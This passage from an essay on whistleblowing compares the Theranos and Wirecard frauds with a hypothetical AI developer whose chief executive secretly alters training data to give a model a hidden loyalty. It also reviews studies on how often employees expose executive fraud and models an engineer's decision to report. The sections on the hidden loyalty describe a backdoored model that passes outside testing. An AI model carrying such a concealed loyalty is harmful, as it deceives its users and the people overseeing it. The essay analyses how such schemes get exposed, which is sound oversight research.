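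Wirecard hired Rajah & Tann, a Singapore law firm, to investigate, and the firm's preliminary report listed forgery, false accounting, cheating, corruption and money laundering among the possible offences. Wirecard's most senior managers received a presentation based on the report on 8 May 2018, but they didn't suspend any of the suspects. Instead, Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, took control of the inquiry, even though he was responsible for the Asian business under investigation.

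This is almost exactly what an engineer at an AI company would have to fear. Wirecard's internal system had worked well up to that point. Two employees had spoken up, a lawyer had listened, headquarters had agreed to secure the evidence, and outside experts had confirmed that there was a case to answer. A rule that sent the report straight to the supervisory board might have kept it from Marsalek, although the board would still have had to act on it.

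Wirecard asked Gill to attend a presentation in Jakarta in person. He refused because an executive he had implicated had boasted that his own wife's family knew drug lords, according to Singapore Management University (2023). Days later, in September 2018, the company told Gill to resign with a good reference or be fired. That same month, Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies. Gill resigned and took copies of the evidence as what he called "a shield".

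### How a regulator came to protect Wirecard

Gill wanted to find another job and forget the matter, but he said Wirecard tried to destroy him. He lost work because of bad references, and he suspected that questions in some job interviews were meant to make him break his nondisclosure agreement. Neighbours told him that strange men were interested in his flat. He couldn't prove that the company had sent them, and he expected the police to find the story far-fetched.

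His mother, Sokhbir Kaur, refused to drop the matter. She contacted the journalist Clare Rewcastle Brown, who put Gill in touch with the *Financial Times*, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Pav Gill (Singapore)*. Reporters worked on the documents for months under tight security and published their first article on 30 January 2019.

Wirecard called the reporting "inaccurate, misleading and defamatory". On 4 February, it announced that its own compliance team had found no evidence for the allegations and that the team suspected personal animosity between employees, according to FinTech Futures' *Wirecard reveals investigation into accounting allegations*. Markus Braun, the chief executive, told analysts he doubted the whistleblower's story.

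Wirecard said the allegations concerned €6.9 million of revenue, €4.1 million of costs and a €2.6 million software transfer, Finextra reported. These sums were tiny for a company of Wirecard's size, so many investors could believe that the problem was a few dishonest employees in Singapore. The €1.9 billion later found to be missing from its accounts was about 275 times the disputed revenue. A whistleblower's evidence may look minor because the fraud is small or because the whistleblower could see only part of it.

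The share price fell sharply, and the German financial regulator, BaFin, treated the fall as the main problem. On 18 February, it imposed a two-month ban on new short positions in Wirecard. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they profit when bad news turns out to be true. In April, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma, on suspicion that they had helped short sellers manipulate the market. Munich prosecutors did not drop that investigation until September 2020.

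BaFin had some reason to be suspicious, since short sellers do sometimes spread false rumours. But Gill's documents described specific contracts and companies that somebody could have checked. BaFin banned bets against Wirecard and accused the reporters before it had established whether the articles were true, which also gave investors a reason to trust the company.

### The missing €1.9 billion

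In October 2019, the *Financial Times* published further documents suggesting that much of Wirecard's partner business was fake. Investors demanded answers, and the company hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit that was supposed to clear it. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it couldn't confirm that most of the profits for 2016 to 2018 were genuine, and cited obstacles to its work, according to TSMP's *When is a Financial Institution not a Financial Institution*.

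Wirecard had claimed to have earned €1.9 billion through the partner business and to hold it in trustee accounts at two banks in the Philippines. For years EY had relied on paperwork from the trustees who supposedly looked after the money. In June 2020, both banks declared the documents about the accounts spurious, and EY refused to sign off Wirecard's 2019 financial statements. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June. Police arrested Braun, and Marsalek fled.

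Wirecard's collapse caused about €24 billion in damage, according to Moechel's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (2026). Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* reported in November 2026 that about 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back. Most of the staff, who had nothing to do with the fraud, lost their jobs.

Braun's trial in Munich began in December 2022. He says the partner business was real and Marsalek and others stole the profits without his knowledge. In September 2026, the presiding judge called this theory speculation and said the court had found no sign that the business existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug*. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager and one of Braun's two co-defendants, has confirmed the main points of the indictment. After more than 300 days of hearings, the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027,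 according to dpa's *Wirecard* (2026). Braun has been in custody since July 2020, and Marsalek is still a fugitive. A Singapore court jailed two former Wirecard finance employees in 2023.

### Why exposure took so long

| | Theranos | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|
| What the witnesses saw | Failed quality checks, deleted data and tests that nobody had validated | Faked contracts and invoices in a colleague's emails |
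| What internal reporting achieved | Insults, and an order to keep processing samples | An outside inquiry that found evidence, until Marsalek took it over |
| Retaliation | Legal threats, private investigators and heavy legal costs | Forced resignation, bad references and suspected surveillance |
| Which recipient acted | The *Wall Street Journal* and CMS | The *Financial Times*, then KPMG and EY |
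| From internal warning to first article | 26 months (August 2013 to October 2015) | Almost 9 months (May 2018 to January 2019) |
| From first article to decisive official finding or collapse | 3 months (January 2016) | 17 months (June 2020) |

The total delay was 29 months at Theranos and 25 months at Wirecard, though the Wirecard delay was about four years if counted from the 2016 warning to EY. At Theranos, most of the delay came before a complaint reached an agency that used its powers. Shultz's 2014 email to New York didn't stop the company, but CMS published its finding only about four months after Cheung complained. At Wirecard, most of the delay came after the evidence was public, because the regulator pursued the people who had published it.

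Both frauds were quick to confirm once somebody with authority looked. A second laboratory can check a blood test, so Carreyrou had his blood tested at Theranos and at a conventional laboratory and compared the results. EY could have asked the Philippine banks directly whether they held the money. The people who supplied the evidence had little power, but it was persuasive because others could check it.

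All the main witnesses also kept evidence. Cheung said she had gathered a lot of evidence that the tests weren't adequate, Courthouse News reported. Rosendorff kept his emails, and Gill his files. If Gill hadn't kept them, Wirecard could have blamed the whole story on a bitter former employee. But keeping evidence exposed each witness to an accusation of theft, and an engineer who copied altered training data would face the same risk.

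### Where an AI case would be easier

Blood samples spoil, so a later test can't always show what Theranos should have told a patient in 2014. Training data, code and messages are digital, so a copy can be as good as the original. If someone preserves the altered examples and the training records in the hypothetical, an expert could examine them years later.

Engineers at a frontier developer are also harder to belittle, because a chief executive who asked a senior researcher what qualified them to judge training data would sound evasive. Many researchers are well paid, so some could afford legal fees like those that nearly ruined the Shultz family's finances, though much of their wealth may be in shares they can't sell. They also have more help available. Gill said frightened employees need an official agency, separate from the police, to tell them what to do. He didn't have one, but an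 AI engineer can now get anonymous advice from AIWI or send a tip to the European AI Office.

Much of the press celebrated Holmes as a visionary until Carreyrou's article, and German officials were proud of Wirecard as a rare technology success. Regulators and reporters already watch the leading AI companies closely, so a reporter who receives a tip about one would probably start out less trusting of the company.

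That advantage could disappear if a government came to see one developer as essential to its economy or security. For BaFin to protect Wirecard, its officials only had to find it more plausible that foreign speculators were attacking a successful German company than that the company was a fraud; they didn't have to be corrupt. An official whose ministry relied on a developer's model could make the same mistake about accusations against that developer's chief executive.

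### Where an AI case would be harder

No test can check for the hidden alteration the way a second blood test could check a Theranos result. Outsiders could ask the model thousands of questions and learn as little as the auditors of Lamerton and Roger's models did. An engineer could hand over the training examples, but the company might reply that they came from a research project and were never used to train the released model. An investigator would need the company's own records to disprove this.

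Another difference is that Theranos and Wirecard were hiding the lack of something they claimed to have, a working device in one case and money in the other. Each had to keep deceiving people, and a patient who took a second test or an auditor who called a bank could expose the fraud at any time. An AI model with a secret loyalty works as customers expect nearly all the time, and the company's revenue is real. Its chief executive has no such shortfall to hide, so the scheme could last indefinitely unless a witness reports it.

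Theranos also produced new evidence every working day. Suppose ten laboratory employees each have an independent 2% chance of objecting in each month they see something wrong. If they see it every month for two years, the chance that at least one objects is about 99% (1 − 0.98²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.992), compared with about 18% if they see it for only one month (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.183). The chief executive's engineers, by contrast, may need to add their examples only once. After that, most of the staff could work on the model for years without seeing anything suspicious.

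A delay could also do more lasting damage. Theranos harmed patients, some of whom made medical decisions based on wrong results, and Wirecard's shareholders lost their savings. But other laboratories could repeat the tests, CMS could shut Theranos's laboratory, and neither company had the power to prevent its own punishment. If the altered model had helped defeat the bill to break up the AI developer, a court couldn't simply void the vote as Das voided the blood tests.

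AI also changes faster than blood testing. If a developer released a new model every four months, it would release six in the 25 months between the presentation to Wirecard's managers and the company's collapse. Investigators would have to work out which of them had inherited the loyalty. The delay would be less harmful if a regulator could suspend a suspect model while investigating it, as the European AI Office may be able to do.

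### The frauds that nobody exposed

Theranos and Wirecard are well known because people found them out. Similar schemes may have succeeded, or ended quietly when the people responsible retired, and nobody can study those. The two cases therefore show that junior staff and a local lawyer are sometimes enough to bring down a company's leaders, but not how often this happens.

The two cases may also make some features of exposure look more typical than they are. Both companies were bound to run into trouble eventually, because Theranos couldn't deliver its product and Wirecard couldn't produce the cash it claimed to have. Executives at a profitable company with a working product would have much more time to hide misconduct. Both cases also had witnesses who kept documents, but investigators seldom learn about witnesses who left without any.

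Even these frauds might have lasted longer if the companies had treated the whistleblowers more carefully. Theranos might have kept Cheung quiet if Balwani had thanked her, promised a review and moved her to another team. Gill was ready to start a new job and put Wirecard behind him, and by his account he changed his mind only because the company kept attacking him and his mother was determined to act. Marsalek and his colleagues could have given him the good reference they had promised. A more careful chief executive would let a troublesome engineer leave with a good reference and all their vested equity, and the case might never become public.

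## How often employees expose their own executives

Several studies of hundreds or thousands of cases give a rough idea of how often employees expose the people who run their company. These studies concern fraud and ordinary workplace misconduct, and none covers leaders who secretly misused AI.

### Who revealed the large American frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studies 216 alleged frauds, including Enron, at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. The cases come from securities-fraud suits that shareholders brought between 1996 and 2004, excluding suits that a court dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. The sample also excludes suits about wrongdoing by outsiders such as investment analysts, so the accusations were mostly against a company's own management. This makes the study more relevant to misconduct by a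 chief executive than most research on whistleblowing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales read roughly 800 news articles on each case to find out who started the chain of events that exposed it.

Of the 216 frauds, companies revealed 64 themselves, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Employees revealed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group, which is about 12% of all 216. Short sellers revealed 14.5% of the 152, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 7%.

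The true figure is probably somewhat higher. Dyck and colleagues credited only whoever acted first, so for Enron they named the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the insider usually called its whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter and the article mentioned no source, they would have credited the newspaper.

More than a third of the employees hid their identity. Of the 17 whose names came out, about 14 (82%) said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. The group is too small for the exact percentage to mean much. These employees had also decided that speaking was worth the risk, and colleagues who kept quiet may have expected worse. But some of the 17 sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had lost their jobs for reporting or had reported in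 revenge for losing them.

Journalists who exposed a fraud did much better. Three years later, 6% had moved to a worse job, compared with 26% of colleagues who had held similar posts. Journalists also revealed a larger share of the worst frauds, and accounted for 24% of cases when Dyck and colleagues weighted each one by its fines and settlements. A reporter would therefore have good career reasons to pursue a story about a frontier developer's chief executive, but the engineer who supplied the evidence would bear most of the risk.

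Legal protection made no visible difference at first. After Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002, the share of frauds that employees revealed fell from 18% to 13%. Most of that fall occurred because auditors became much more active, and their share rose from 6% to 24%. Excluding cases that auditors revealed, the employees' share fell from about 19% to 17%. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is a small reward for someone whose colleagues now shun them, and no reward if the fraud bankrupts the company.

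### The frauds that stay hidden

A study of exposed frauds can't show how many go undetected, but the same economists later estimated this indirectly. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors after the Enron scandal, and reporters, investors and short sellers examined these companies with unusual suspicion. Suppose fraud then came to light at 3% of them and at 1% of similar companies with other auditors. If the two groups had been equally likely to commit fraud beforehand, normal scrutiny would have been catching at most a third of the frauds, since even intense scrutiny misses some.

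Their best estimate of the detection rate from the real data is also about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 45%. They estimate that 10% of large listed US companies commit alleged securities fraud in an average year. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, the true detection rate would be higher than estimated. Earlier research found no such difference, at least in how often companies had to correct their accounts.

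Together, the two studies suggest that employees reveal about 4% of large corporate frauds (0.33 × 0.12 ≈ 0.04). The share is about 6% for securities fraud of all kinds, which is closer to what the first study covered and has an estimated detection rate of 47%. Both figures are rough, but they are far too low for anyone to assume that an employee will expose a dishonest chief executive.

### Tips about ordinary misconduct

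Employees seem to do better at exposing ordinary fraud. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked investigators around the world to describe the largest case each had investigated since January 2024. In the 2,402 usable replies, tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits did. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed about 24% of the frauds.

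Owners and executives committed only 16% of these frauds, but theirs were much more serious:

| | Ordinary employees | Owners and executives |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $50,000 | $475,000 |
| Median time before detection | 8 months | 23 months |
| Dismissed afterwards | 75% | 52% |
| Received no punishment from the organisation | 2% | 12% |

ACFE doesn't report how many of the tips were about executives, so the 43% figure may not apply to them. Executives' frauds may last longer because staff are afraid to report them, or because executives can hide them better. The sample leaves out any fraud that nobody investigated, and a chief executive can often prevent an investigation. ACFE counts only people who enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources, so it wouldn't count a founder who used the company's AI to gain political power.

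Frauds with three or more participants lasted a median of 12 months, the same as frauds with one. This is surprising because, under Grimes's leak formula, a secret comes out sooner when more people share it. Perhaps larger groups attempt schemes that are harder to detect, or recruit people who would otherwise have noticed the fraud.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) links more internal reports to fewer fines and lawsuits. Its data came from NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's anonymous reporting tool. The reports covered matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation. The result doesn't show that a hotline works when the accused runs the company. Companies with active hotlines are also typically older and more profitable, which may partly explain their better record.

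### The decision to report as an inequality

An engineer who finds the altered training examples has to compare what a report might achieve with what it might cost. In a simple version, the engineer reports if

bV + R > r(L − C).

b is the chance that the recipient believes the report and acts on it, and V is the most the engineer would pay to see the misuse stopped. R is the engineer's average reward, counting the chance of getting nothing. r is the chance of retaliation, L is what retaliation would cost the engineer, and C is the average compensation they would recover afterwards.

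The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose the engineer has $2 million of equity and would lose all of it to retaliation. The chance of retaliation is 50%. The engineer values a successful report at $2million, and the chance of success is 20%. There is no reward or compensation. The expected benefit is $400,000 and the expected loss is $1 million, so the engineer keeps quiet. Each of the other rows changes only one term.

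| Change | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Does the engineer report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | No |
| Anonymity cuts the chance of retaliation to 10% | $400,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Average compensation of $1 million after retaliation | $400,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Average reward of $700,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| A more capable recipient raises the chance of success to 60% | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |

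Anonymity costs very little to provide, but it can make a report less convincing if the recipient can't question the sender. If anonymity also halved the chance of success, the benefit would fall to $200,000, no more than the expected loss. The engineer can't guarantee their anonymity. *Snitches get stitches*, a paper on how to leak documents safely to journalists, surveys cases where operational or technical failures exposed the source and concludes that whistleblowers often depend on other people's motives and abilities.

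Compensation would have to average more than $1.2 million to change the decision, so an engineer with an even chance of winning in court would need an award of more than $2.4 million after legal fees. An award that large is unlikely if the court counts only lost salary.

A whistleblower's expected reward would have to exceed $600,000. With a 20% chance of success, the payment would have to exceed $3 million. The False Claims Act, the US law on fraud against the government, gives whistleblowers 15 to 30% of what the government recovers, so the government would have to recover more than $10 million at a 30% share, or $20 million at a 15% share. With the same chance of success, a 30% share of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would have an expected value of only $60,000.

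A more capable recipient helps more than the other changes. Anonymity and rewards can persuade the engineer to send a report, but four out of five such reports would still fail. With a capable recipient, the engineer sends a report, and three out of five such reports succeed.

People differ most in V, the value they place on success. Daniel Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit agreement even though he expected to lose nearly $2 million by doing so. Someone who valued success at more than $5 million would report even in the first row of the table. A rising share price helps the leader by increasing what the employee expects to lose. If the equity doubled in value, the expected loss would rise to $2 million, and no single change in the table would be enough to make the employee report.

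Accomplices have another reason to speak, because they could be taken to court if they keep quiet. Dyck and colleagues thought avoiding legal liability mattered in 35% of the cases with a named employee. Prosecutors could strengthen this motive by offering leniency to whichever of the chief executive's five engineers comes forward first.

### Why threats work and quiet companies may be dangerous

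The chance of retaliation also depends on what the recipient does with a report. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a game in which a witness can report a wrongdoer to an authority. The authority can't verify the report and has to decide whether to intervene. The wrongdoer can't see the report but can see whether the authority intervenes, and can threaten to punish the witness if it does.

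Suppose an engineer is the only possible witness, and a regulator inspects the company only when the engineer reports. An inspection then proves to the chief executive that the engineer talked, so he can threaten to ruin the engineer if inspectors ever arrive. If the threat works, there is no report, inspection or punishment for anyone to notice, and the regulator sees a company without complaints.

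Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an authority has to make its response reveal less about whether it received a report. Suppose the regulator inspects 80% of the time when it has a report and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If the chief executive thought there was a 20% chance that the engineer would report, an inspection would now raise his estimate only to 40% (0.2 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.4).

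The threat also becomes weaker if the chief executive punishes the engineer after every inspection. Reporting then raises the chance of punishment by 50 percentage points instead of 100, because an engineer who keeps quiet may be punished too. With $2 million at stake, the extra expected loss from reporting falls from $2 million to $1 million. The chief executive would also have to punish a loyal engineer 30% of the time to carry out his threat, and could lose people he needs.

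The drawbacks of this policy are that the regulator leaves a fifth of the reports without an inspection and inspects some innocent companies. The regulator could leave fewer reports uninspected by delaying some inspections until the next routine visit. The European AI Office, for example, could regularly request training records from every large developer, so that a request after a tip looked like any other. A board could do the same by having outside lawyers check a random sample of projects every month.

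These precautions matter most in a compartmentalised project. If only three people could have seen the altered examples, almost any unusual question from a regulator would point to them. The precautions matter less once the engineer has handed over evidence that investigators can verify, because the case no longer depends on the engineer's word. Even then, the chief executive may work out who copied the files.

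Effective threats also make the number of reports a misleading measure of misconduct. Suppose one company has 10 cases of serious misconduct a year and witnesses report half of them, while another has 40 cases and frightened witnesses report 5%. The first company receives five reports and the second receives two, though the second has four times as much misconduct. A regulator who sent inspectors to the company with more reports would send them to the one with less misconduct.

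In an article for NAVEX Global (2018), Stubben and Welch recalled that many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero hotline reports. A company can easily achieve this by not telling its staff about the hotline or by making them uncomfortable about using it. So if a frontier developer announced that it had received no complaints about its chief executive, outsiders would learn almost nothing unless they also knew whether its staff felt safe to complain.

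### Rewards and false accusations

The main evidence in these studies that cash rewards encourage employees to report fraud comes from health care, where the US government pays many of the bills, so employees can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies. But the percentages imply that the sample included only about 20 health-care frauds, and nobody assigned the rewards at random, so something else about the industry could explain part of the gap.

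Three whistleblowers whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but such cases took five to ten years. An engineer might not be able to afford to wait that long. A reward based on the penalty also gives a whistleblower a reason to wait until the offence has grown. The best time to report a secret loyalty is before the company releases the model, and a fixed payment for verified evidence would avoid that incentive to delay.

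Critics object that rewards and easy reporting encourage people to accuse the innocent. Dyck and colleagues looked for evidence of this in weak shareholder suits, which they defined as those that courts dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. A smaller proportion of suits were weak in health care than elsewhere. This is reassuring, but it doesn't account for false tips that might have harmed a manager without reaching a court.

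Deliberate liars have little to gain from a reward that depends on the authorities proving the case. Honest mistakes are a bigger problem, particularly at a company where some researchers train secretly loyal models to study them. Suppose a reward raises the number of correct reports from 10 to 20 and the number of mistaken ones from 10 to 40. Investigators would find twice as many real cases, but the share of reports that were correct would fall from a half to a third. That would be well worth accepting if investigators could check a report by quietly reading a project's approval records, but it would do great harm if every report led to a chief executive's suspension.

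Heavy punishment can also make accusations less reliable. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person in power who could abuse several others, each of whom can report him. If the punishment is large compared with what he gains from abuse, he has more reason to leave the rest alone after abusing one. Each potential accuser is also more willing to report if they expect others to. People then decide largely by guessing what their colleagues will do, and in the extreme their reports reveal almost nothing about whether he is guilty. One remedy the paper proposes is a lighter punishment.

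An engineer with a copy of the training data is in a stronger position than these accusers, because the evidence doesn't depend on how many colleagues support it. But the engineer may have only a suspicion. In that case, whoever receives the report could first preserve the records and have an outside expert examine the model, which would do little harm to an innocent chief executive. Dismissal or prosecution could wait until the evidence was much stronger.
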